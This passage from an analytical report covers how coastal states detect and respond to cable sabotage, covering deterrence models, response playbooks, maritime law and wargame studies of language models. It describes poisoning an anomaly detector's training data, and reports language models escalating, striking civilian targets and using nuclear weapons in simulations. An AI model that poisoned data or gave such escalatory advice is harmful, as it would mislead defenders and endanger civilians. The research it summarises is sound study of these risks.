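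Trying to be more certain can also backfire. In a second example, the United States sees suspicious traffic from North Korean servers after 75% of attacks and 25% of the time when there was no attack. It retaliates only if the probability that an attack occurred is at least 50%. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, North Korea attacks at 25% of its opportunities.

American analysts then discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, and they can find it in a quarter of attacks. Suspicious traffic without the snippet now looks more like a false alarm, so the United States becomes less willing to retaliate for it. North Korea can raise its attack rate to a third, because analysts find the snippet too rarely for it to deter attacks by itself.

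A defender can limit this harm by committing to a response in advance. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky found that commitment makes every attacker attack less often, but that the best policy does not punish more harshly after every signal. In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), they recommend strong retaliation when an attack's origin is clear and restraint when it is not. Writing the response into software is one way to commit to it, provided the designers include the restraint.

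These results concern deterrence by punishment. If new sensors on the coastal state's cable detect more dragging anchors but cannot help identify a sponsor, the model implies that deterrence may suffer. The sensors could still be worth buying to protect the cable.

### Corrupting the data

An opponent can also interfere with a detector before it examines a suspicious ship. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) lists several ways to do this, including stealing a model's internal settings, blinding or spoofing its sensors, and poisoning its training data with misleading examples.

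Suppose one ship in a thousand stops over the coastal state's cable, and a model of normal traffic adds about 10 to the anomaly score of any ship that does. An opponent then arranges 320 harmless stops over the following year, among about 10,000 ordinary passages. About one ship in 31 in that year's data has stopped there, so after the developers retrain the model on it, a stop adds only about 5. The developers would probably label all 320 voyages innocent because no cable broke. The opponent might not need ships, since forged AIS tracks would have the same effect if they slipped into the training data.

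Kunertova argues that AI creates no fundamentally new kind of weakness compared with existing cyber risks, but that the consequences grow as commanders depend on it more. She also warns that foreign interference in complex systems is hard to distinguish from an ordinary malfunction. If the coastal state's detector begins to miss ships that stop, its engineers may look for a software fault and never consider sabotage. Her conclusions come from interviews, a workshop and invented scenarios, so they identify plausible attacks but do not measure how often those attacks would succeed.

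*The Next Battlefield Is Perception, Not Territory*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, focuses more on the people who read the output. If manipulated data repeatedly confirm what analysts already believe about an adversary, the analysts become more certain without learning anything. The article recommends that separate reviewers routinely look for planted data and engineered patterns, but it offers no evidence about how well such reviews work. Kaspersky's researchers did a similar review when they checked a perfect match by hand.

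### Independent sources and secret thresholds

The usual reply is that a defender with several independent sources is hard to fool, and both documented cases support this. A webcam and satellite images exposed the false warship tracks, and investigators of Olympic Destroyer used server records and documents that the forged header did not affect. Kunertova advises NATO to diversify its early-warning systems.

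But independent evidence may arrive too late for an immediate response. A radar satellite helped to expose the warship tracks, but it photographs a given place in Europe only about every other day. When AIS showed the American destroyer *Roosevelt* four nautical miles inside Russian territorial waters in November 2020, the track was so short that no image was available to check it. The tanker takes only about 13 minutes to cross the strip around the cable.

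Requiring sources to agree makes it harder to provoke a response with forged evidence but easier to hide real sabotage. If the coastal state acts only when radar and the cable's sensors both flag a ship, a forger must fool both, but a saboteur needs to defeat only one. Acting on a single source has the opposite effect. The coastal state can reduce this problem by letting one source trigger a radio call but requiring several before a boarding.

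Keeping a threshold secret makes it harder for an opponent to evade. Baliga and colleagues note that an improvement attackers do not know about can only help the defender, but they consider it unrealistic to assume that attackers know nothing about it. An opponent can learn a fixed threshold by testing it, as the captain did in six voyages. The Olympic hackers forged a fingerprint that, as far as Kaspersky knew, nobody had yet used to attribute an attack.

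A threshold that changes at random is harder to learn. If the limit on silence varies each night between 5 and 15 minutes, a captain who stays silent for nine minutes has a 40% chance of exceeding it on any one night and a 78% chance of exceeding it at least once in three nights. He can still stay under the limit by keeping his silence to less than five minutes, but that leaves him much less time to work unseen.

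The coastal state should make the punishment public even if it keeps the threshold secret, because a threat can deter only people who know about it. It can announce that it will prosecute anyone who damages a cable without publishing what triggers an alert. Kunertova also favours concealing how NATO's sensitive AI systems work, as long as this does not weaken accountability inside the alliance. A random threshold could make that condition awkward to meet, because an officer might have to explain why the patrol boat went out after nine minutes of silence one day but stayed in port after twelve the day before.

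## Choosing a response: options, legal limits and predicted reactions

Once the coastal state has an alert about the tanker and a rough idea of who might be responsible, it has to choose a response. The table lists the main options, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Response | In the tanker's case | Can the coastal state take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | Keep the radar on the ship | Yes, and the crew need never know |
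| Hail | Tell the captain by radio to check his anchor | Yes |
| Shadow | Send a patrol boat to follow | Yes, by recalling the boat |
| Warn privately | Raise the matter with the large state's ambassador | Mostly, since the public hears nothing |
| Attribute publicly | Name the large state as responsible | Hardly, because a retraction does not erase the accusation |
| Board or arrest | Put police aboard and detain the crew | Partly, by releasing the ship |
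| Sanction | Bar the ship and its owner from ports and banks | Largely, by lifting the sanctions |
| Act covertly | Secretly disrupt the network that hires such crews | Not once the other side finds out |
| Use force | Fire on the ship or its escort | No |

A more costly response can be easier to reverse. Sanctions, for example, usually cost more than a public accusation but are easier to withdraw. Diaz would use sanctions before other economic tools because a government can adjust their severity to how sure it is, and because they do not send the signal that a military move would.

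The responses that take the fewest resources also need the least evidence. A navy needs neither proof nor permission to follow a ship on the open sea. In October 2023, the Norwegian navy shadowed the container ship *Newnew Polar Bear*, the main suspect in the Balticconnector case, as it sailed over Norway's gas pipelines, according to Sytas and Kauranen of Reuters. But even approaching a ship can provoke a forceful response. *Deterring Russia Beneath the Waves* (Paukkunen and Black, 2026) recounts that Moscow sent fighter aircraft in 2025 to deter Estonian authorities from approaching a shadow-fleet vessel.

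### Three ways for software to choose

The simplest method is a fixed playbook, which pairs each situation with a response. Under the coastal state's playbook, the system might hail any ship that sets off the stricter alert rule by falling silent and moving slowly near the cable. If the ship does not answer within three minutes, or the cable detects an anchor, the system would send the patrol boat and wake the duty officer. The tanker sets off the stricter rule, so the system hails it. The captain answers that his engine has failed and his anchors are up, and the cable detects no anchor, so the playbook requires no further action.

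Lawyers can check such a playbook line by line before any incident, and officers know what to expect from it. But it covers only the situations its writers foresaw. These two lines, for example, don't cover a tanker that answers politely and then circles back over the cable.

Software can instead compare the expected costs of several responses. This extends the earlier rule, which compared a single response with doing nothing. Let p again be the probability that the ship is hostile and F the cost of responding to an innocent one. Let L be the damage that a hostile ship would still do despite the response. Then

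expected cost = (1 − p) × F + p × L

The table uses invented costs in millions of euros. It assumes that a radio call turns back one saboteur in ten and that the patrol boat arrives in time to prevent half the damage.

| Response | F | L | Cost if p = 1.2% | Cost if p = 19.5% | Cost if p = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 0 | 10 | 0.12 | 1.95 | 6.00 |
| Hail | 0.001 | 9 | 0.11 | 1.76 | 5.40 |
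| Patrol boat | 0.1 | 5 | 0.16 | 1.06 | 3.04 |
| Boarding | 5 | 0 | 4.94 | 4.03 | 2.00 |

With only the alert as evidence, the probability of sabotage is 1.2%, and the radio call has the lowest expected loss. The break-in at the cable company raises the probability to 19.5%, which makes the patrol boat the better choice. Boarding has the lowest expected loss only when the probability is above about 50%.

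This comparison leaves out the large state's reply. A game model includes it by working backwards from what the large state would do after each response. Suppose the coastal state is 60% sure of sabotage and is considering boarding. Accepting the boarding would cost the large state €20 million, because other countries might start boarding its tankers too. Sending a warship would cost it €8 million, so the model predicts that it would send one. If the confrontation would cost the coastal state €30 million, the total cost of boarding rises to €32 million. The patrol boat is the better choice because the large state would ignore it, so its cost stays at about €3 million.

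But the answer depends on figures that the coastal state has to guess. If a warship would cost the large state €25 million, it would accept the boarding, and boarding would again be cheapest. When the coastal state is unsure, it can give the warship a probability q. Boarding is then cheaper than the patrol boat only if

2 + 30q < 3.04

which means that q must be below about 3.5%. Hardly anyone could claim to know another government's intentions that precisely, so in this example the game model mostly argues for caution.

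A coastguard could use the cost comparison and the game model in advance to write a better playbook, then follow that playbook during an incident. The tanker crosses the strip around the cable in about 13 minutes, which leaves little time to debate another government's motives.

### The Council on Foreign Relations playbook

Diaz wrote his playbook for American officials who have to help an ally under attack, and it does not calculate costs. It offers four strategies, each of which requires a different degree of confidence about who is responsible:

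- Monitor means collecting intelligence and looking for patterns. Circumstantial signs are enough to begin.
- Contain means protecting likely targets and disrupting the attacker's helpers without accusing anyone in public. It takes medium confidence.
- Deter and Respond means naming the state responsible and imposing costs such as sanctions and expulsions. It takes high confidence that the state acted deliberately.
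- Transform means trying to end the campaign altogether through heavy sanctions, changes to alliances and diplomatic agreements. It takes very high confidence.

Each strategy has its own danger. An attacker may mistake monitoring for acquiescence, or may adapt faster than the defender can protect its cables. Diaz concedes that naming the attacker may speed up escalation instead of deterring it.

For the tanker, only Monitor and the protective parts of Contain are available. Even after the break-in, the probability that the crew are saboteurs is 19.5%. If half of all saboteurs worked for a state, the probability that a government sent this crew would be below 10%.

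Diaz wants governments to set their attribution thresholds before a crisis because the time for an effective reply can run out while investigators gather evidence. His model is the British response to the nerve-agent poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018. Britain publicly blamed Russia within nine days, and more than 25 states joined in expelling Russian officials within weeks.

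Diaz's preference for reversible steps is in tension with this model, which gives a central role to public attribution, one of the hardest steps to take back. He argues that each attribution makes the next attack less worthwhile for the attacker. He partly resolves the tension by requiring high confidence before any attribution.

The playbook's timetable is also much slower than a coastguard's. Officials set up a task force on the first day and search the previous one to two years for linked incidents by the third day. They then spend the rest of the month building the case for attribution. This may suit a government facing a campaign, but a coastguard still needs its own rules for dealing with the ship in front of it.

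### Why the *Newnew Polar Bear* got away

The ship's escape after the Balticconnector break is Diaz's main example of what happens without an agreed response. Other accounts describe two further obstacles.

The first was identifying the ship. Suspicion initially fell on Russia, and early open-source reports supported it because the Russian cargo ship *SVG Flot* had been near the pipeline (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). More careful analysis showed that the *Newnew Polar Bear* had been closer. By the time investigators could narrow down the suspects, the ship had reached Russia's Arctic waters, according to *'Newnew Polar Bear' Containership Set to Return to Europe via Arctic* (Humpert, 2025).

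The law was the other obstacle. The ship ignored Estonian and Finnish requests to stop (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and neither country could simply force it to. The Barents Observer (2023) reports that Finland would have arrested the ship if it had not been in international waters. Finnish investigator Risto Lohi said the authorities had been constantly ready to act if it entered Finnish territorial waters.

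An agreed protocol might have sped up the identification or ensured that a request for permission to board was ready to send, but it could not have given Finland the power to make an arrest where it had none. Diaz's explanation is therefore incomplete. A government that adopted his thresholds without changing its legal powers might well lose the next ship too.

Diaz also counts this case as part of a Russian campaign, although the ship was Chinese-owned and registered in Hong Kong. According to Via Baltica's *Estonia*, Estonian officials reject the claim that it was an accident, partly because the ship's speed suddenly fell from 11 knots to 6 when it struck the pipeline. The drop in speed is good evidence that the crew noticed something, but it does not connect them to Moscow.

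### Giving the thresholds to a machine

Software needs a numerical threshold in place of a phrase like "high confidence", whose meaning officials can debate in each case. Suppose the coastal state's system recommends a private warning to the ambassador once the probability of sabotage passes 15%. After the break-in, the probability is 19.5%, so the system recommends the warning. But that figure relies on a guess that such a break-in has a 1% chance of happening in an innocent week. If the chance is really 2%, the probability of sabotage is only about 11%, and the system recommends nothing.

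A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Investigators might put the chance of sabotage at 50% because a month of work left two explanations equally likely, or because they know almost nothing. In the second case they would probably wait for more evidence before accusing anyone, but a fixed threshold would be applied the same way in both cases. Intelligence agencies often avoid this problem by reporting likelihood separately from their confidence in the judgement. A response system could do the same and require a minimum of both.

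A system that acted on the first reports about Balticconnector might have recommended measures against Russia because of the *SVG Flot*. Its designers could reduce that risk by requiring more evidence for responses that are hard to reverse. Early reports could then justify a search for the ship but not a public accusation.

Reversible steps help only if someone reverses them when the evidence changes. In the tanker's case, the satellite image of the oil transfer cut the probability of sabotage to 2%, which made the radio call a better choice than the patrol boat again, so the boat should return. If a playbook set out when to begin each response but not when to end it, the boat would keep following a smuggler.

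### The "strategic friction" tool

In December 2021, US Indo-Pacific Command, the American military headquarters for Asia and the Pacific, briefed Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks on a software tool for predicting how China would respond to American actions. A defence official cited in VOA's *US Builds New Software Tool to Predict Actions* said the tool calculates "strategic friction", using data since early 2020 on significant events that affected relations between the two countries. It covers planned arms sales, warship passages and congressional visits to Taiwan up to four months ahead, and is meant to flag any that might provoke an outsized reaction.

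The command has not published its method or any comparison of its forecasts with what China later did. There was also little data to learn from, because the period from early 2020 to the briefing contains fewer than six separate four-month stretches, most of them during a pandemic, and no war. That is hardly enough to learn what would make Beijing use force, though it may be enough to learn what draws an angry statement.

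Testing the tool is difficult even for people who can see its forecasts, because they can check a predicted reaction to a visit only if the visit goes ahead. If the tool predicts a severe reaction and the visit is called off, they never learn what China would have done. Over time, the record would consist mostly of visits that the tool rated safe, and the most important warnings would remain untested.

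Two academics raised deeper doubts in The American Conservative's *The Military’s New Toy to Prevent War With China*. Jonathan Askonas said that earlier software of this kind forecast riots and protests, in which many people act without central direction. A government, he said, acts strategically. He expected a serious crisis to begin with an accident or a decision at the top of the Chinese government, and thought such software could predict neither. Nicholas Dujmovic wondered whether the software could recognise when a power is making threats it does not intend to carry out.

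Research from the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, gives their doubts some support. In *Managing Escalation While Competing Effectively in the Indo-Pacific*, Frederick, Gunness and colleagues (2022) found that China's level of concern about an American activity does not directly correlate with how aggressively it responds in the near term. China might respond to a very worrying move with economic pressure or inducements, or change its policy over several years. A single friction score could therefore rank activities correctly by how much they worry Beijing and still mislead a commander about the danger.

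Frederick and colleagues also found only a few features that make the most escalatory responses likely, such as involving Taiwan or threatening China's nuclear forces. Their framework assesses an activity by its location, the allies involved, the military capabilities and the publicity around it. *Anticipating Chinese Reactions to U.S. Posture Enhancements* (Gunness, Frederick and colleagues, 2022) offers a similar framework for changes in where American forces are stationed. Outsiders can read and criticise these frameworks, but not the command's software.

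Thunderforge is the nearest thing to a successor to the friction tool, although it is a general planning system. DefenseScoop (2025) describes it as combining large language models with simulations and wargames played by software agents. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command first used online AI tools in its Pacific Sentry exercise in April 2025 and planned to add Thunderforge in the next phase, according to Defense One (2025). The command's *Joint Warfighter Experiment 2025* (2025) reports that other AI tools sped up the drafting of options that November.

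Drafting options faster does not necessarily make them better. Scale AI, the company behind Thunderforge, wrote that senior leaders lack credible proof of which tools improve plans. It proposed comparing staffs with and without such tools in every major wargame. As a vendor, Scale AI has an interest in selling more trials, but these comparisons would supply the kind of evidence that the friction tool never had.

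### When the other side knows about the forecast

Some American critics called the friction tool an "appeasement app". In The Washington Times (2021), several former officials warned that Beijing could use it to steer American policy by displaying anger. They assumed that commanders would cancel any action the tool scored as risky, although a commander could also use the warning to prepare for the reaction. Their concern about manipulation is still serious, and the tanker example shows how it would work.

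Suppose the large state cares enough to send a warship in one in five of the cases where the coastal state announces a boarding. It has protested loudly in 80% of those serious cases and in 20% of the others. After a loud protest, the chance of a warship is then

0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 50%

The coastal state trains its software on this record and starts calling off boardings after loud protests. Once the large state notices, it protests loudly every time. A warship now follows only one protest in five, but the software still forecasts a 50% chance of one, so the coastal state gives up boardings it could have carried out safely. It also collects no data that would correct the forecast, because it can't observe how the large state would have reacted to the boardings it called off.

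Conversely, a government that wanted a confrontation could stay quiet before an action it meant to punish, so that the software rated the action as safe. Dujmovic said that if he worked for Chinese intelligence, he would try to penetrate the system to observe American decision-making.

Some forecasts of a government's reaction stay accurate even after that government learns of them. A government with a real red line usually wants others to predict its reaction, because a threat deters only if others expect it to be carried out. If the two sides are already in equilibrium, neither has a reason to depart from a correct forecast. Actions that take resources or carry risk are also harder to fake than words, so the coastal state's software should give more weight to fighter aircraft sent to protect a tanker than to an angry press release.

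### When a state may use force

A response can be unlawful even if the forecast is accurate and the estimate of costs is sound. The UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against each other, but preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects, are armed attacks. The United States has long argued that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence. Under either interpretation, a response in self-defence must be necessary and proportionate.

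A cut cable would rarely qualify as an armed attack under the court's view. Homeland Security News Wire's *Winning the Undersea Knife Fight* summarises a RAND report which concludes that cutting cables clearly warrants a military response only if it has a catastrophic effect on the nation, such as severe economic damage. Governments still have some discretion. Norway has announced that it may treat an attack on its critical infrastructure as an armed attack, as Diaz notes, and NATO regards the question as a political decision in each case.

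It is legally unsettled whether many small attacks can add up to one armed attack. If they can, software that links incidents could help make the legal case for using force, but a false link could help make force seem lawful when it is not.

The International Court of Justice has also set a demanding standard of proof. In 2003, it rejected an American claim of self-defence for attacks on Iranian oil platforms. One of the attacks had followed the mining of an American warship, and the judges found the evidence that Iran had laid the mine highly suggestive but not conclusive. A probability score might therefore persuade a cabinet but fail to meet such a court's standard.

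The coastal state is far from having a case for self-defence, because the cable still works and no one has shown that the large state was involved in the tanker's behaviour.

### Countermeasures

International law allows a wronged state to respond by breaking one of its own obligations, as long as it does not use force. For example, if a treaty gives the large state's airline the right to land in the coastal state, suspending that right would normally be unlawful but can be a lawful countermeasure against sabotage. Expelling diplomats and imposing some sanctions are unfriendly but break no obligation, so they are lawful without meeting the conditions for a countermeasure.

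The UN's International Law Commission set out those conditions in 2001, and most governments treat them as a good guide to the law:

- The other state must be responsible for an unlawful act. A private crew's conduct generally counts only if the state instructed, directed or controlled them.
- The wronged state must first demand that the other state stop, then give notice of its countermeasure and offer to negotiate. It may take urgent steps to protect its rights without that notice.
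- The countermeasure must be in proportion to the injury.
- It must not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.
- Its purpose must be to make the other state comply, so it must end when that state does, and its effects should be reversible as far as possible.

Attribution is usually the hardest condition to meet. Mint's *Inside the race to protect submarine cables from sabotage* notes that Western officials have struggled to prove that any captain acted on orders from Moscow or Beijing. A Taiwanese court jailed a Chinese captain for deliberately damaging a cable, but China blamed a Taiwanese smuggling operation. The International Cable Protection Committee said in 2025 that it knew of no verified case of state-sponsored cable sabotage since the Second World War.

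A state that takes countermeasures bears the risk of being wrong. If it turns out that the large state was not involved with the tanker, the coastal state has broken the air treaty, however reasonable its suspicion was. It remains liable even if it follows Diaz's advice to act on a high probability, which may be politically sensible. If software triggered countermeasures whenever it estimated at least an 80% probability that the target state was responsible, and those estimates were accurate, up to one in five countermeasures could be unlawful.

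Governments disagree about whether a state must always give notice before responding to a covert cyber intrusion. Britain's attorney general argued in 2018 that prior notice is not always required, because a warning could reveal the victim's capabilities. Governments that insist on notice would presumably consider an instant automated response lawful only if it was urgent or broke no legal obligation.

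A countermeasure may be directed only at the responsible state, but the tanker flies the flag of a distant island country. Boarding it outside territorial waters without that country's permission would infringe that country's rights. So even firm proof that the large state had sent the ship would not by itself make the boarding a lawful countermeasure.

### Whether allies may join in

The coastal state is small, so the large state might barely notice losing its landing rights there. The coastal state would like its allies to take countermeasures too, but governments disagree about whether uninjured states may do so. The International Law Commission left the question open in 2001. In the Nicaragua case, the court had said that only the states Nicaragua had harmed could have taken countermeasures against it, which excluded the United States.

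The recent debate has mostly been about cyberattacks. Estonia's president argued in 2019 that states not directly injured may take countermeasures to support a victim. France's defence ministry rejected the idea the same year. New Zealand has been open to it, while Canada concluded in 2022 that too few states had exercised or claimed such a right to establish that it exists.

Supporters argue that without collective countermeasures, the law protects only states strong enough to protect themselves. A large aggressor can ignore one small neighbour but not twenty countries at once. Opponents fear that powerful states would appoint themselves enforcers in other people's disputes. Twenty countermeasures that are each proportionate to the injury might also be excessive together, and nobody is responsible for assessing their combined effect.

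In 2022, many countries that Russia had not attacked froze its central bank's reserves. Supporters of letting uninjured states take countermeasures see this as evidence that states already accept the practice. But few of those governments called the freeze a countermeasure, and they were responding to an invasion, which violates an obligation owed to every state. Cutting a cable between two countries much less clearly violates such an obligation. Allies can avoid the dispute by expelling diplomats, sharing intelligence or imposing sanctions that break no obligation. Damage to a cable may also injure the states at both ends, and each could then take countermeasures in its own right.

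An alliance's response software would have to reflect its members' different views of the law. If Estonia and France received the same alert with the same confidence, one might consider a response lawful and the other might consider it unlawful.

### Powers over foreign ships

A coastal state's powers over a ship depend heavily on where the ship is. In its territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles (22 km) from the coast, the state can generally arrest people aboard a passing foreign ship for a crime committed during the passage if the consequences reach its territory. Its exclusive economic zone extends from there up to 200 nautical miles from the coast. The state controls fishing and drilling in that zone, but foreign ships are free to sail through it, and as a rule only a ship's flag state may stop the ship.

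Warships may board a foreign merchant ship outside territorial waters without the flag state's consent in a few cases, such as suspected piracy or slave trading, or when the ship has no nationality. If the distant island country replied that the tanker was not on its register, the coastal state could treat it as stateless and send officers aboard to check its papers. An 1884 treaty also lets its members' warships examine the papers of a ship suspected of breaking a cable. The United States used it in 1959 to board a Soviet trawler off Newfoundland.

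A government can sometimes avoid the legal limits on boarding a foreign ship outside its territorial sea by getting the ship to enter it. According to EJIL: Talk!, Finnish authorities urged the crew of the *Eagle S* to enter Finland's territorial sea and boarded the ship there.

Whether the coastal state can try the crew is a separate question. The *Eagle S* trial first failed because the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea leaves prosecution over an "incident of navigation" to the ship's and crew's own countries. According to The Maritime Executive's *Tanker Anchor Dragging Case Reopened by Helsinki Appeals Court*, the appeal judges held that the episode stopped being such an incident once the coastguard had told the ship to raise its anchor. Helsinki Times reports that the District Court accepted jurisdiction over the *Fitburg*'s crew because their intentional offences had consequences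 in Finland. If higher courts uphold the appeal judges' reasoning, a radio call can help establish jurisdiction as well as gather information. The coastal state should then give the tanker a clear instruction about its anchor, and the state's software should record the words, the time and the reply.

A coastal state without jurisdiction depends on other states to act. The convention requires every state to make it a crime for its own ships to break cables deliberately or through negligence, but such laws may achieve little. Hong Kong charged the *Newnew Polar Bear*'s captain with criminal damage over about HK$400 million of harm to the Balticconnector gas pipeline. PortNews' *Hong Kong drops Baltic gas pipeline damage charge against Chinese boxship captain* reports that prosecutors dropped the charge on 18 November 2026 because they could not contact several witnesses in mainland China. The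 captain admitted two safety offences, including sailing on without enough anchors, and paid a HK$4,000 fine.

*Closing Legal Loopholes that Endanger Subsea Cable Infrastructure* (Check, 2026) proposes strict liability, along with monitoring and tougher penalties. Under strict liability, whoever causes the damage is liable even if nobody can prove intent or carelessness, which investigators have found hardest to establish. Until the law changes, Diaz suggests using existing powers, such as environmental enforcement, safety rules and port inspections.

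### What software can contribute

Software can supply some of the facts for each of these judgements, but how far it can go varies a great deal.

| Question | What software can supply | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Is the ship in territorial waters? | A radar position compared with the charted boundary | The officer on duty, unless states dispute the boundary |
| Does the flag state recognise the ship? | A search of ship registers and a draft request | The flag state |
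| Did a government direct the crew? | Links between owners, payments and messages | Ministers, and perhaps later a court |
| Is a countermeasure proportionate? | Estimates of the injury and of the measure's effects | Ministers, on legal advice |
| Is this an armed attack? | The extent of the damage and any linked incidents | The government, and its allies if it asks for help |
| Is the response worth a confrontation? | A range of likely reactions | Political leaders |

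Someone can quickly check the answers to the first two questions, so a playbook can safely depend on them. For example, it could rule out boarding whenever the ship is outside territorial waters and the flag state has not agreed.

Software cannot calculate whether a response is proportionate. It can estimate that a broken cable cost €2 million and that suspending an airline's landing rights would cost €3 million a month. But the law also takes account of the gravity of the wrong and the importance of the rights involved, and it has no formula for weighing a day without internet access against a month without flights. If a system rated the suspension "87% proportionate", that figure would depend on weights that someone had chosen without a legal rule to set them.

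## What language models choose in simulated crises

A language model can recommend a response without a playbook or a table of costs. An officer can paste in a report about the tanker, list the options and ask for advice in ordinary words. Planning systems such as Thunderforge already use language models, so researchers have tested which options these models choose in simulated crises.

### From a situation report to a recommendation

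The model works from a single text called a prompt. The prompt usually opens with standing instructions, such as "You advise the coastguard. Pick one option and give a short reason," followed by the situation report and the list of options. The model calculates how probable each possible next word is, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. These probabilities reflect the writing it learned from and any later training in which people rated its answers. Unless the prompt asks it to, the model may not compare costs or consider how rare hostile ships are.

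A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest words. At temperature T, each probability changes to

new p = p^(1/T) / sum of p^(1/T) for all choices

Suppose a model at a temperature of 1 answers "hail" 60% of the time, "patrol boat" 30% and "board" 10%. At 0.5, those shares become 78%, 20% and 2%, and near zero it always answers "hail". If five officers each ask the same question at a temperature of 1, there is a 41% chance that at least one gets a recommendation to board the tanker. In practice, models usually write some reasoning before the answer, and one different word early on can lead to a different choice.

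### Turning choices into scores

To compare models, researchers score the actions the models choose. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes and reuses an influential scoring method that Rivera and colleagues devised in 2024. Each country chooses from 27 actions, which score from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. Thirty peace offers would cancel out one nuclear attack, so a model that rarely launches one can still have a modest average score.

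Another method is to use a ladder of increasingly severe actions. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) uses one with 30 steps, scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. Everything from a diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war falls between 3 and 100. Limited sanctions score 20 and border incursions 50, which is a small gap on this scale even though the two are vastly different for a coastguard. Payne reports that the most accurate model's forecasts of its opponent's next action were off by 85 points on average. An error of that size could span the range from a formal protest to missile strikes deep inside a country.

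Some researchers avoid such scales and report how often a model picks certain kinds of action. These rates are easier to interpret, but they still depend on which actions the researchers offered and which they counted as escalation.

### The experiments of 2024

Rivera and colleagues ran simulations in which one language model played eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each simulation started from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. After each day, a language model summarised what had happened, and the model playing the countries chose each country's next actions. The researchers ran each simulation ten times and tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0.

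According to Elbaum and Panter, every model escalated at first, none de-escalated over the course of a simulation, and the researchers found no pattern that would have predicted the jumps in escalation. The most escalatory was GPT-4-Base, the only model that had not been trained on human ratings. This suggests that such training restrains models somewhat, but a single model without it is weak evidence.

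In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a wargame about a US-China crisis. Later papers summarise the result differently. Payne writes that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) says only that the models' responses can be more aggressive and that they shifted when the scenario changed. This wording allows for cases where the models and the experts agreed.

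### Strikes on civilian targets

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, adapted Rivera's simulation to test whether models respect the laws of war. The study is about open conflict, and the "grey zones" in its title are legally doubtful targets, such as power stations that serve both soldiers and civilians. Six countries, all played by the same model, chose three actions in each of 14 turns. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models, split evenly among the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

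All three models attacked purely civilian targets, such as hospitals or refugee camps. Gemini 2.5 did so in about 17% of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Llama 3.1 in 67%. Strikes on dual-use targets were much more common, at about 15 to 17 per simulation. Drinkall used past attacks to estimate the civilian deaths per strike, and the average rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

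Half of the 30 available actions were military strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. Five of the 30 were attacks on civilian targets, and a simulation contained up to 252 choices (6 × 14 × 3). Choosing at random would have produced about 42 attacks on civilian targets per simulation, whereas Llama 3.1 averaged 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.9. The models mostly avoided these attacks, but not reliably enough for anyone to accept their targeting advice without checking it.

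### Nuclear threats and nuclear use

Payne, a researcher at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total. In each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

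His results are easy to misread because "nuclear" covers both words and weapons. At least one side engaged in nuclear signalling in every game, and both did in 95% of them. Signalling starts with announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. This table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level:

| Model | Signalling (125 or more) | "Tactical use" (450 or more) | Threat against cities (850 or more) | Strategic nuclear war (1,000) |
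|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne also writes that tactical nuclear use occurred in 95% of games, counting any action that scored at least 450. But on his ladder, threats to destroy cities score higher (850 and 950) than limited nuclear strikes (450 to 725). A game in which one side threatened a city but no one used a nuclear weapon would therefore count towards the 95%, so the share with actual nuclear use may be lower.

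Strategic nuclear war occurred three times in the simulations, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a final warning once and a campaign of smaller nuclear strikes once, and a random accident built into the game escalated each choice to strategic nuclear war.

No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or withdrawing. The rules may explain much of this. The side that chose the more severe action gained territory, and enough territory won the game. The prompts also described backing down as disastrous for a leader. In one, appearing weak would cause allies to defect, and in another, hesitating meant annihilation. People playing under the same rules might have refused to concede too.

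The result most relevant to a coastguard is that GPT-5.2 escalated further in games with a deadline. Its median peak on the ladder was 900 in those games, compared with 175 in open-ended ones. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight games with a deadline. The games with deadlines also had different stories and stakes, so Payne could not fully isolate the effect of time pressure. Still, a prompt that includes the 13 minutes left before the tanker clears the cable might produce more forceful advice than one that leaves out the time, and developers should test both.

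Gemini twice predicted that GPT-5.2 would hold back, based on GPT-5.2's record of restraint, in the same turn that GPT-5.2 launched the attack that ended the game. The COMPASS evaluators suspected that their software similarly relied too much on information it already had.

### A drilling platform near Svalbard

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a wargame much closer to grey-zone activity, which the National Security Institute at George Mason University in Virginia ran in November 2025. An off-the-shelf model, identified in the report as ChatGPT 4.0, played Russia against fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from twelve NATO countries.

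The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform, escorted by warships, in Norway's exclusive economic zone near Svalbard. The attachés had to decide whether it was a commercial venture, civilian infrastructure or a military encroachment, and the organisers deliberately gave them incomplete information. In each of the five turns, they had thirty minutes to agree on a response by majority. If they failed, the alliance did nothing, although individual countries could still act. ChatGPT received the same scenario and produced one national decision per turn. A game director checked its decisions for obvious errors but did not rewrite them.

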